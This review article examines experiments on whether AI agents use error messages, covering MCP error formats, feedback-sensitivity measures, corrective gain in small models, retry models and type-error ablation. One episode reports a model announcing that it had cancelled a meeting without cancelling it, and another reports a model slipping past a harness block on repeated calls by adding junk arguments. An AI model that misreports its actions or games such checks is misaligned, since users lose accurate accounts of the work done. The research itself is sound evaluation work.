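# Do AI agents use what error messages say? Experiments that remove, degrade or falsify feedback

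## Agents, error messages and the question being tested

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads files, runs commands or calls web services, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. When an action fails, the environment usually returns error feedback, such as an error message, a test report or a status code, and the agent makes another move, here called the fallback action. Developers write error messages on the assumption that the text guides this move. Researchers test the assumption by withholding the text, shortening it or replacing it with something untrue, and then recording whether the fallback action changes. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2026, and many use small or open-weight models, so the results apply primarily to the models tested.

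### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and standing instructions into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back for the model to choose again. The running record of actions and results is called the transcript. Until the text passes a length threshold, Codex only adds to it, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. After that, the harness replaces the text with a shorter one.

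Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes one step of the loop as a formula:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the transcript before step t, a(t) is the action, o(t) is the observation the environment returns, and ⊕ means appending. According to Gumaan, almost every agent framework implements this literally, so the exact text of a failed call stays in the transcript beside its error message. Gumaan's "corrective gain" measures whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

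A failure therefore reaches the model only as text in its history. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, call the first request that contains a failed result the "decision step". At this step, the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer the user in text.

The software between a tool and a model determines how much error information reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, has two kinds of error. A protocol error reports a problem such as an unknown tool or a malformed request. A tool execution error is returned as an ordinary result with an `isError` flag and explanatory text. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), client programs should pass execution errors to the model and may pass protocol errors. An accepted proposal, Model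 Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classified invalid arguments as execution errors because a model can use a validation message to correct its call only if the message enters its context.

### What an error message can carry

In an example from the Model Context Protocol's developer guide *Errors*, a model asks for a note called "drafts", which does not exist, and the tool returns "No note with id 'drafts'. Known ids: welcome". From this message the model can learn that the call failed, which argument was wrong and why, and which ids it could use instead. The guide advises programmers to put the recovery hint in the text because the model has nothing else to work with.

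Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, divides the possible contents into six parts and codes each separately, because a message can have any of them without the others:

- the fact that something failed;
- the broad response that fits, such as repairing the request, logging in, waiting, choosing another tool or stopping;
- the specific cause;
- the thing to repair, such as a parameter or a credential;
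- a repair that software could execute without guessing a missing value;
- the conditions for a safe repeat, such as how long to wait and whether the first attempt already had effects.

Mehan then provoked 21 failures on ten MCP servers and coded each one twice, first from the machine-readable fields alone and then with the text. The fields alone identified 18 of the 21 as failures and supported a broad response in 8, but gave a specific cause in none. With the text, all 21 were recognisable as failures, a cause was identifiable in 19 and something to repair in 18. No message contained a complete repair or the conditions for a safe retry. The sample is small, Mehan coded it alone, and it leaves out rate limits, timeouts and half-finished operations, where the conditions for a retry matter most. The results still suggest that an agent without the text would often have little information beyond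 the fact that something failed.

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 widely used MCP servers. Nearly every message gives the cause, and 949 add a next step. Half of those steps are right only under conditions that the server cannot observe, such as the caller having a terminal. A message written in good faith can therefore direct an agent to do something it cannot do.

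### Feedback sensitivity

Suppose an experimenter stops an agent just before it chooses its next action and changes only the error feedback, leaving the rest of the transcript the same. Feedback sensitivity is the distance between the agent's distributions over next actions with the original feedback and with the changed feedback. The definition compares distributions because a model may choose different actions when given the same text.

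A common measure of this distance is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability.

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Suppose that under message A an agent retries the same call with probability 0.7, corrects it with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. Under message B the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means that the two messages never lead to the same action. If the messages were equally likely, an observer who knew both distributions and saw a single next action could correctly guess which message the agent had received 75% of the time, against 50% by chance.

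The figure depends on how the experimenter sorts the actions. An agent that corrects the file path under one message and the file permissions under another has changed its behaviour completely, but it scores 0 if the experimenter puts both actions in the category "correct". Small samples inflate the figure. If an agent ignores the message and chooses between two actions with equal probability, three runs under each of two messages will show an average distance of about 0.31, although the true distance is 0. Xu and Wu drew three runs per text in each scenario, but they compare averages over many scenarios, where such noise largely cancels.

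To hold the transcript fixed, Xu and Wu replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working tools, up to a chosen call. They made that call fail, saved the state of the environment and continued from the saved state with six different error texts. Gumaan also gives every model the same failed action. If each model had supplied its own mistakes, larger models would have contributed rarer and harder ones, and a comparison between sizes would have confused the effect of model size with the difficulty of the items. Position in the transcript should also be held fixed, since Woo and colleagues found that the same guidance can lead to different actions when it arrives in the tool result or in a new user message.

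Some experimenters read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its actions. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each of the action's tokens, the short pieces of text in which the model writes. It is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.72. Gumaan uses this measure to score the same failed call twice, once after a notice of failure and once after a notice of success. If the model ignores the notice, the difference between the two scores is zero.

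Agents can be highly sensitive to the text of an error message and still respond to it incorrectly. Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, that could act only through the benchmark's tools. When a login had expired and the message gave only this cause, the models completed 82% of tasks on average. When the message also contained a terminal command, which they could not run, they completed 45%, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 75% to 6%. On a rate limit, agents completed 5% of tasks when the message gave only the true cause and 59% when it said only "Operation failed.", because agents that knew of the limit mostly stopped. Stopping counted as a failure only because this environment would have accepted the same call again immediately. Xu and Wu point out that web conventions support stopping there.

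A high score does not prove that an agent used the error message. When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as an amount written with its unit where the tool required a plain number, completion rates with every message text were within four points of the rate with "Operation failed." The models could see the faulty call in the transcript and what to change. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) makes the similar point that a model that never calls a necessary tool can have about the same final accuracy as one that calls it and ignores the result. The experiments most relevant to the question therefore examine the agent's next move as well as the final outcome.

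### Removed, degraded and falsified feedback

Experimenters change the feedback in three main ways. They remove it, so the agent learns nothing from the environment about what went wrong. They degrade it, for instance by cutting a full report down to one word, or they falsify it.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) keeps the agent loop fixed and compares three conditions, in which the tool returns clean evidence, no task evidence or misleading evidence. The gap between clean and absent evidence measures how much reliable feedback helps. The gap between absent and misleading evidence shows whether a false result only cancels that help or leaves the agent worse off than if it had relied on its own knowledge.

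Removing an error message may not keep its information from the agent. In a small check in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), the experimenters hid an error that the agent had already seen. In all nine cases, the agent ran another command and got the same error again, which never happened when the error stayed visible. The agent recovered the information but used an extra step to do so. An experiment that scores only final success could miss this effect.

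Removing an error message also changes the length of the transcript, and a second attempt may succeed by luck. Placebo feedback controls for length by replacing the message with one that has the same form but no information about the failure. Blind resampling controls for luck by having the agent make a fresh attempt from the original prompt.

### Four agents and one failed file read

An agent has to find a port number in a configuration file. It tries to read config/settings.yml, but the read fails because the file is named settings.yaml. The agent can read files, check their permissions, list folders, search for names and ask the user questions. The experimenter returns one of four messages: only the word "error"; the true cause, "No such file"; the true cause with a hint, "No such file. Search for 'settings'."; or a false cause, "Permission denied".

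Consider four hypothetical agents. A rote agent goes through a fixed sequence after every read, whatever comes back: read again, list the folder, search by name, report to the user. A failure-triggered agent starts this same sequence only when the result carries some mark of failure. An obedient agent carries out any remedy that the message contains or, if it finds only a cause, applies the usual remedy for that cause, and it checks nothing. A diagnosing agent holds a belief about the cause, in the modest sense of a working hypothesis that evidence can overturn, and it looks for such evidence before it commits itself. Their next actions would be these:

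| Agent | "error" | True cause | True cause and hint | False cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rote | reads again | reads again | reads again | reads again |
| Failure-triggered | reads again | reads again | reads again | reads again |
| Obedient | reads again | lists the folder | searches for "settings" | asks the user for access |
| Diagnosing | reads again | lists the folder | searches for "settings" | inspects the permissions |

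All four messages report a failure, so the experimenter can't use them to distinguish the rote agent from the failure-triggered one. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change whether the message reports a failure. If the harness answers the failed read with "Request received", the rote agent still repeats the read, while the failure-triggered agent goes on to the next part of its task.

When the message giving the true cause is reduced to the bare "error", the rote and failure-triggered agents do not change their next action, so their feedback sensitivity is 0. The obedient and diagnosing agents both switch from listing the folder to reading again, so theirs is 1. This shows that these two agents use the content of the message. But removing or shortening the message cannot show how they use it, because it leaves no claim for the obedient agent to follow or the diagnosing agent to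 test.

A false cause can distinguish the obedient agent from the diagnosing agent. The distance alone won't show the difference, because both agents change their next action completely between the true and the false cause and score 1 again. The obedient agent asks the user for access and waits. The diagnosing agent inspects the permissions, discovers that no such file exists, rejects the locked-file explanation, lists the folder and opens settings.yaml. The first action is sometimes not enough to tell them apart either, because the difference may appear only in how the diagnosing agent responds to the result of its check.

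For the test to work, the agent must be able to find evidence against the false cause. If it can't inspect permissions or list the folder, asking for access is sensible. Even if it can, a reasonable agent may act on a plausible message when it has no reason to doubt it and checking would take a lot of work. Checking a false message is therefore stronger evidence for a belief than following it is against one. But checking can also be a habit. An agent that inspects permissions after every failed read would appear to be diagnosing the problem in the last column of the table. Adding a second false cause that calls for a different check, such as "Disk not mounted", would reveal the habit.

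A real model may not match any one of these types. It may diagnose a wrong path but obey a login error. Still, some published results resemble one type more than the others. In a side test, Mehan gave two small models the 21 recorded failures, five times each, and asked them to pick a response. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions when it saw the error as returned, in 39 when Mehan added a code for the cause, and in all 105 when a sentence gave the cause and the preferred response. Mehan interprets the perfect score as compliance with a message that contains the answer, which seems to fit the obedient agent. Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the preferred response 6, 5 and 30 times in the same three conditions, so it did not comply reliably when given the answer. The test asked only for a label, so neither model had to repair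 anything.

Xu and Wu's experiment comes closest to the four messages, but they falsified the remedy and always left the cause true. In 48 of the 68 trials where GPT-6 Astra read the terminal command and made no repair, its final message left the repair to the user, although its tool list included a login tool. This is strong evidence that an unusable instruction can keep the model from making a repair it usually makes unaided. The experiment does not show what the model would do with a false cause.

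When an agent gets past an obstacle, what this shows about goal pursuit depends on how it did so. It may have understood the obstacle, in which case we would expect it to look for a way around an unfamiliar one too. Or it may have tried its habitual fallbacks until one worked, and then its success shows only that its habits covered this case. A record of the successful run is consistent with both explanations. Controlled experiments can help distinguish them, but they do not show what happens inside the model. Woo and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to stop after unrecoverable errors by adding a new user message after the failed call. They attribute the change to the structure of the conversation and claim no internal cognitive mechanism.

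## Whether a recorded failure makes the same action less likely

In August 2026, Gumaan tested six small language models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that recording a failed call and its error message in the transcript made every model more likely to write the same call again. An error message should make a repeat less likely, unless the fault was temporary. Later measurements on larger models suggest that a recorded failure does make a repeat less likely, but the result also depends on how the experimenter picks the failed calls.

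### Corrective gain

Gumaan froze an agent just before a call that was going to fail. Each test item consisted of standing instructions, a goal, some steps that had already succeeded, a failing call, the error that the environment returns for it, and the call that would have worked. The models generated nothing at this stage. Gumaan's program only computed the log-probability of the failing call, once after a transcript that ended before the attempt and once after a transcript that also contained the attempt and its error. The difference between the two is the corrective gain:

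G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error))

Here C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the failing call, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes that call next. G is positive if the recorded failure has made the call less likely and negative if it has made the call more likely, which Gumaan calls feedback inversion.

The items came from two environments, ToolShed and CodeRepair. ToolShed is a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and similar tasks. Gumaan made failing calls by breaking correct ones in one of eight ways, such as dropping a required argument, misspelling the tool's name or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expected 2026-09-19. In CodeRepair, an action is a whole Python function that should solve a short exercise from MBPP, a public collection of programming problems. Gumaan made a single edit to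 a working solution, such as flipping a comparison, and kept the edited version only if it failed the exercise's tests. The error text in CodeRepair is the Python interpreter's output, so Gumaan did not choose its wording.

On ToolShed the gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats. That is −1.03 nats per token of the call, which makes each token about 2.8 times as likely. The gain was negative on at least 90% of the items for every model, so the average does not come from a few extreme cases. The three smallest models also ran on CodeRepair, where the gain averaged −73.55 nats. A program has about five times as many tokens as a tool call, and the gain per token was again close to −1 nat.

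Gumaan also used two measures that are easier to picture than nats. The first is the probability of the failed call within a fixed set of four candidates, which also includes the correct call and two other wrong ones. Averaged over the six models, this repeat probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The second is how often the model produces the failed call under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This never happened before the attempt, but afterwards the model reproduced the call token for token on 19% of items.

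| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.142, 0.875 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.117, 0.753 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.013, 0.602 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.006, 0.296 | 0% |
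| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.009, 0.246 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.050, 0.476 | 27% |

The models differ considerably. The three SmolLM2 models account for almost all of the 19%. Qwen3-0.6B has the second-largest inversion in nats, yet it never repeated a failed call under greedy decoding. An action can remain improbable even after a large increase in its log-probability. For example, an increase of 13.91 nats multiplies a probability by about 1.1 million, but a call that started at one in a billion would still be written only about once in 900 tries.

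With the failed call in the transcript, the log-probability gap between it and the correct call shifted by 13.12 nats in favour of the failed call. The correct call usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value, and its log-probability also rose, by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call's rose by much more. If the transcript had made all similar text equally more likely, the agent's choice between the calls would not have changed.

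### Copying and meaning

The record of a failure puts two things into the transcript, the text of the failed call and the notice that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan scored the same call after two invented results as well. One was a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded.", which leaves the outcome open. The other reported that the call had succeeded. The neutral version defines the two terms:

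copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral))

The copying term is the effect of having the call's text in the transcript, and the meaning term is the additional effect of marking that call as failed. Their sum is −G. If a model responds to the error by doing something else, the meaning term should be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term.

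Here are the figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured from the transcript before the attempt:

| What the transcript contains | Change in the call's log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| No attempt yet | 0 |
| The call and a neutral acknowledgement | +9.91 |
| The call and a message that it succeeded | +11.01 |
| The call and its error message | +13.91 |

The call's text alone adds 9.91 nats, and replacing the neutral acknowledgement with the error adds another 4.00, which gives 13.91 nats toward repetition. About 71% of the effect in this model therefore comes from copying. Across the six models the share is 83%. (For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two terms miss the total by a few tenths of a nat, probably because the averages cover slightly different items.)

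To explain why the presence of a string would have this effect, Gumaan points to earlier research on induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and repeat what followed it. This mechanism is plausible, but Gumaan measured only output probabilities and did not look for induction heads in these models.

On ToolShed the meaning term was positive for all six models, so the error message pushed them further toward the call that had just failed. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more to copy. The comparison with the success message is cleaner, because both messages report a definite outcome. Five of the six models were more likely to write the call after a failure message than after a success message, although the difference could be chance for two of them.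 Only SmolLM2-135M was less likely to write it after a failure message, by 0.54 nats.

In program repair the meaning term had the right sign. For SmolLM2-360M, the interpreter's output lowered the log-probability of the broken program by 0.67 nats, while the program's presence in the transcript raised it by 71.02. Gumaan concludes that the problem is the harness, which supplies the string to copy, rather than the models' grasp of error messages. The program-repair figures fit this conclusion, but the tool-call figures fit it less well, because there the notice of failure did almost nothing to make the failed call less likely, even apart from copying.

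### Changing the message

If a failed call becomes more likely mainly because the model copies it from the record, changing the error message should have little effect. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the standard record raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 19 nats on average. Cutting the error down to a category name changed that increase by −0.28 nats (95% interval −0.68 to 0.11). Expanding the error with the tool's signature and a hint naming the right argument changed it by −0.20 nats (−0.48 to 0.08). Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed it by +0.07 nats, with an interval that also includes zero.

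In these two models, a more informative error message made almost no difference to how likely the model was to repeat the failed call. The reported figures cover only that call, so a detailed hint could still help a model choose the correct replacement over other wrong ones.

Extra copies of the call had more influence. When the error message quoted the failed call, as Python's error reports do, repetition became on average 0.71 nats more likely. The increase was 1.31 nats in SmolLM2-135M but only 0.10 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it could be chance, so the evidence for this effect comes from one very small model.

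Repeated failures had a clearer effect, which appeared in both models. When the transcript showed the same call failing twice, the call was 3.33 nats more likely than after a single failure. After three failures, it was 4.03 nats more likely than after one. The third failure added much less than the second, but an agent that is already stuck still becomes more likely to repeat the call with each failure, despite the error messages.

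### Controls

Some of the rise could come from having any failure in the transcript. To test this, Gumaan recorded a different wrong call as failed, with its own genuine error, and scored the original call, which no longer appeared in the transcript. The original call's log-probability was 13.71 nats lower than under the standard record. So of the roughly 19 nats in these two models, about 14 depend on the exact string and five remain without it. But Gumaan had made both wrong calls by spoiling the same correct call in different ways, and they shared most of their tokens, so some copying was still possible. The 13.71 nats are therefore a lower bound on the part due to the exact string. A failed call from an unrelated task would have given a tighter estimate.

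In the remedy Gumaan proposes, the harness removes the failed call from the transcript and puts a short description in its place, such as the tool's name, the kind of error and a remark that the call is not repeatable. Across the six models, this removed 76% of the inversion. To test whether the benefit came from the wording, Gumaan cut the description down to a notice that attempt 1 had failed. On the two models tested, this notice lowered the call's log-probability by 18.62 nats, against 16.37 for the full description, so the wording evidently did not matter. With the notice, the failed call ended up about as likely as it had been before the attempt, as one would expect if the model can't identify the failed call from the notice.

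The remaining concern was that an error message is longer than "Call recorded." and pushes the call further back in the transcript. Gumaan padded the neutral acknowledgement with meaningless identifiers until it matched the error in length. Averaged over models, the copying term rose from 14.50 to 16.64 nats and the meaning term fell from 2.84 to 2.43. Gumaan writes that most of the meaning term was an effect of position and that less than one nat remains, but the figures do not support this, since the term fell by only about a seventh. The main result is unaffected.

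None of these controls addresses how the failing calls arose. Before the attempt, greedy decoding produced none of the spoiled calls in any of the six models on ToolShed, so the models would not have made these mistakes by themselves. The probability of such a call has little room to fall and much room to rise. Agents in real use, by contrast, mostly fail on calls to which they assigned the highest probability. The size of the inversion also varied with the kind of mistake. When the spoiled call wrote to a read-only system file instead of the requested report, the gain was between −30 and −52 nats. When an argument had the wrong type, Qwen2.5-0.5B's gain was −0.7, indistinguishable from zero. Gumaan acknowledges that the gain is a ratio, so a very unlikely call can stay unlikely after a large rise.

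### Episodes in which the model made its own mistakes

The part of the study in which the model acted freely is therefore more informative. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 ToolShed tasks under greedy decoding, with at most six steps per task. Gumaan ran the tasks with six harnesses that differed in what the model saw after a failure or in which strings it could write. The repeat rate is the share of failed actions that match an earlier failed action in the same episode character for character. An episode counted as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and used up its steps.

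| Harness | Tasks solved | Repeat rate | Episodes ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record of call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard record plus "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard record, failed strings blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, failed strings blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

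Deleting the failed step produced by far the most repetition. A greedy model always writes the same thing after the same text, and deletion restores the text that led to the failed call, so the model repeats the call until its steps run out. An agent that fails five times in this way has repeated itself four times, a rate of 80%, so the measured rate is about as high as it could be.

In the free episodes, the model almost always repeated its failed call when it had no record of the failure. With the record, the repeat rate was 31%. The record therefore made the model less likely to repeat its own mistakes, whereas on the frozen items it had raised the probability of the failed call. Gumaan describes the two parts of the study as agreeing, but on this comparison they show opposite effects. The effects differ because the frozen items began with calls the model would never have chosen, while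 the free episodes began with calls that were already its first choice.

The cause of the reduction is less clear. The error message may have led the model to change its choice, but any addition to the transcript might have done the same, because a small change in the text can alter a greedy model's first choice. The study did not include an episode in which failed calls received only a neutral acknowledgement, which would have helped to separate these possibilities. The 31% rate is also still high for a model that has the error in its context.

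Blocking failed strings reduced the rate to 8%. Once the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

Neither deletion nor blocking helped the agent solve tasks. It solved 42% of tasks with either blocking or the standard record, and 33%, or two fewer tasks, with deletion. One passage in the paper says that success rose when a description replaced the failed call, but the table shows a fall from 42% to 33%. The same passage says that the "do not repeat" instruction increased exact repeats, but the table shows a fall from 31% to 24%, which could be chance. The instruction did raise the share of solved tasks by 17 points, with an interval from 4 to 33, and Gumaan declines to offer a mechanism for this. The experiment used one model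 and 24 tasks, so differences of two or three tasks mean little.

One episode illustrates why blocking did so little to improve success. The model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance correctly but wrote the file's content as Python code, which the tool rejected, and it sent the same call five times. With blocking on, it kept the faulty content and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument, and the harness accepted each variant as a new call. Gumaan also counted repeats after sorting each call's arguments, to catch superficial rewordings, and got the same 8%. That check also misses calls with an extra argument, so the 8% understates how often the model in effect repeated a call. Besides repeating calls, the model wrote prose where the harness expected a call in 18% of its actions, for example announcing that it had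 cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

### Retrying in a contaminated context

Deleting the failed attempt is a standard recommendation. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, supports it with a probability model in which earlier failures contaminate later attempts. A task consists of T tool calls that must all succeed. In the first attempt each call fails with probability ε0, and the attempt succeeds with probability p0 = (1 − ε0)^T. After a failed attempt, its record stays in the transcript and each call fails with a higher probability ε1, so every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability p1 = (1 − ε1)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is then

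P(K) = p0 + (1 − p0) × (1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1))

The first term covers success at the first attempt, and the second covers a failed first attempt followed by at least one success among the K − 1 contaminated retries. If the harness clears the transcript before each retry, every attempt has the higher probability p0, and the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − p0)^K. Yang proves that this is always greater than the chance with contaminated retries, but the proof assumes that a recorded failure raises the error rate.

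The evidence for that premise comes from the published results of Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts with a 76.1% chance each would have solved 98.6%. From these results, Yang calculates that a retry succeeds with probability p1 = 11.3%. With eight calls per attempt, the error rate per call rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry, a 7.1-fold increase. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. But the model has two free parameters, p0 and p1, and only two data points, so it would have fitted any plausible pair of pass rates equally well.

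Retries may also succeed less often because the issues left after the first attempt are the hard ones. Yang's comparison with two other coding agents supports this. USEagent and OpenHands started each retry fresh, so earlier failures could not contaminate later attempts. USEagent solved 33.2% of issues at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, where independent attempts would have given 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, where independent attempts would have given 79.0%. These shortfalls of 37 and 35 points are about twice Verdent's 17. With USEagent's figures in the formula, the chance of success drops from 33.2% at the first attempt to about 6.8% at each later one, which would look like severe contamination even though the agent carried nothing over. Yang attributes these shortfalls to task difficulty and lists difficulty among the things the model leaves out. Verdent's shortfall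 could have the same cause, so these data do not show that contamination occurs, although the formula is a sensible way to describe it if it does.

Yang advises clearing the context before every retry as "always beneficial", but Gumaan found that deleting failed steps led to more repeated calls than any other harness. The results differ partly because Yang's model restarts the whole task and counts solved tasks, while Gumaan's harness deletes a single failed step and counts repeated calls. The more important difference is whether a retry involves chance. In Yang's model, each fresh attempt is a new draw that succeeds with probability p0. Under greedy decoding, an agent that failed from a given text will fail from it again, and Gumaan says that the result is specific to deterministic decoding. If the agent samples its actions, a fresh attempt can differ from the failed one, which makes blind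 resampling a serious competitor to feedback. Gumaan ran no sampled episodes and Yang ran no agents, so neither study compares cleared and retained transcripts for agents that sample their actions.

### Larger models

The inversion weakened as the models grew. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain went from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −18.62 at 360 million and −13.91 at 1.7 billion. The copying term accounts for this change, while the meaning term stayed near 2.3 nats. In Gumaan's words, larger models "copy less; they do not read the error better". A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan uses the line to describe a direction and refuses to use it as a forecast. Gumaan made all the measurements alone, on a laptop without a graphics processor, and also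 wrote the ToolShed tools, tasks and error messages. Gumaan released the code and raw scores, and the probe takes little enough compute for others to run it on larger models.

In an appendix, Woo and colleagues made a similar measurement, computing the corrective gain on their own synthetic test items for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain was +0.45 nats per token in a group of models from 3 to 35 billion parameters and +0.52 in a group from 27 to 70 billion. These averages mean that the record of failure cuts the probability of each token of the failed call to about 64% and 59% of what it was. In about 12% of items, the record still made the failed call more likely. Woo and colleagues could not score the Gemma 4 models because their conversation format puts the tool result in the same turn as the call.

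The two studies differ in their items as well as their models, so their results may not reflect a threshold between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In the scenarios of Woo and colleagues, the agent looks something up, and when the fault is temporary, the failed call was the right one and the agent should send it again. A model presumably gives such a call a high probability before the failure, which leaves room for it to fall, whereas Gumaan's spoiled calls started near zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is smaller than any model in the appendix, also repeated its own failed calls less often with the record than without it. Testing both ranges of models on both sets of items would separate the effect of model size from the effect of the starting probability. The appendix gives only an average for each group, and the analysis was exploratory, outside the plan that Woo and colleagues had fixed in advance.

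A positive gain isn't always desirable, either, because an agent should retry a failed call after a temporary fault. In the first study by Woo and colleagues, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried in at most 37% of such cases when they saw the plain error.

No corrective gain appears to have been published for frontier models. Measuring it requires the probability the model assigns to a string the experimenter chose, which commercial interfaces seldom return. Researchers have counted how often models repeat themselves in ordinary runs, but without comparing them to versions of the same runs that omit the failure from the transcript. The counts therefore can't show whether the recorded failure made repetition more or less likely.

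*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting exact repeats. Four models answered questions by querying databases and searching Wikipedia, and the paper reports the share of tasks in which the agent made the same call with identical arguments at least twice. When agents chose one step at a time on a set of multi-part Wikipedia questions, the share was 0.4% for Qwen3-235B, 0.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 39.5% for GPT-5-mini and 45.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. When the search tool returned one document instead of ten, and so failed more often, Gemini's share rose to 66.9%. In one run it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, reworded the search, got another error, and repeated the reworded search unchanged.

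These percentages are not comparable with the 31% in ToolShed, because Otani and colleagues count tasks with at least one repeated call, whether or not the first call failed, and their agents could make up to 30 calls per task. The figures are evidence against the idea that repetition simply fades as models improve, because the two reasoning models repeated calls far more often than the two standard ones on these questions.

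Otani and colleagues also ran the same models in a second mode, in which the agent plans every step at the start and replans only when a call fails. Gemini repeated a call in 5.9% of tasks in this mode, compared with 45.5% in the first mode. With the weaker search tool, the figures were 13.9% and 66.9%. Both kinds of agent read the same history, including the failed call, when they replan, so a failed call in the transcript is not enough to make this model loop. Otani and colleagues conjecture that an agent is more likely to revise its strategy when it has to plan all the remaining steps than when it only has to name the next one. The planning agent also makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to repeat itself.

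Other benchmarks define repetition more loosely. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, counts repeated calls to similar tools as a loop, even if the calls are not identical. It reports that agents escaped from loops in 35.7% of cases and that weaker models were caught in them more often. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and got 23.4% of answers right, whereas GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected tool faults in 1,920 trials, and Woo and colleagues cite it as finding that, in as many as 22.2% of trials, agents made at least three consecutive calls to one tool. *EmailBench* (2026) counts failed runs in which a model called the same tool twice in a row with different arguments, which happened in 23.9% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 and 70.1% for GPT-5.5-R. This definition includes corrected retries but excludes exact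 repeats, so a high figure may be a good sign.

*RoboARCade* (2026) tested the most recent frontier models, Sol, Opus, Fable and Astra, on controlling a robot and tracked what happened when a model retried a failed subtask. When a try failed because it was imprecise, the next try failed the same way in 46% to 67% of cases and succeeded in 9% to 37%, depending on the model and the setup. After a wrong approach, the next try took a wrong approach again in 38% to 76% of cases. Fable and Astra recovered more often than Sol and Opus. However, these figures count repeats of a kind of failure, and two imprecise grasps can come from quite different commands. A model that read its feedback correctly but adjusted its aim too little would count as repeating the failure.

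## Removing or shortening the error message

Corrective gain covers only the call that failed. Ablation experiments test whether an error message also helps an agent choose a call that works. Researchers run the same tasks through the same agent loop several times, changing only how much the feedback contains, from nothing or a bare notice of failure up to the complete error output, and compare how many tasks the agent completes at each level. If the success rate rises with the level of detail, information in the message must have influenced what the agent did.

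### Sixty programs with one type error each

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, applied this design to type errors. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a list, and a type error occurs when a program uses one kind where it needs another. With help from Claude models, they prepared ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines in Shplait, a teaching language. They then made six faulty versions of each program, each with a single small edit, for a total of 60. Every edit had to cause a type error and make at least five tests fail. In an earlier version of the study, some faults were in code that no test reached, so the agent could pass the tests with meaningless changes.

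Shplait's type checker infers types from how the program uses each value. It reports an error where two inferences conflict, which can be some distance from the mistake. The reported line was the faulty one in 39 of the 60 programs. In the other 21, the mistake was up to 44 lines away, though in five of them it was only one line away. The agent's instructions warned that the reported location might not be the source of the error.

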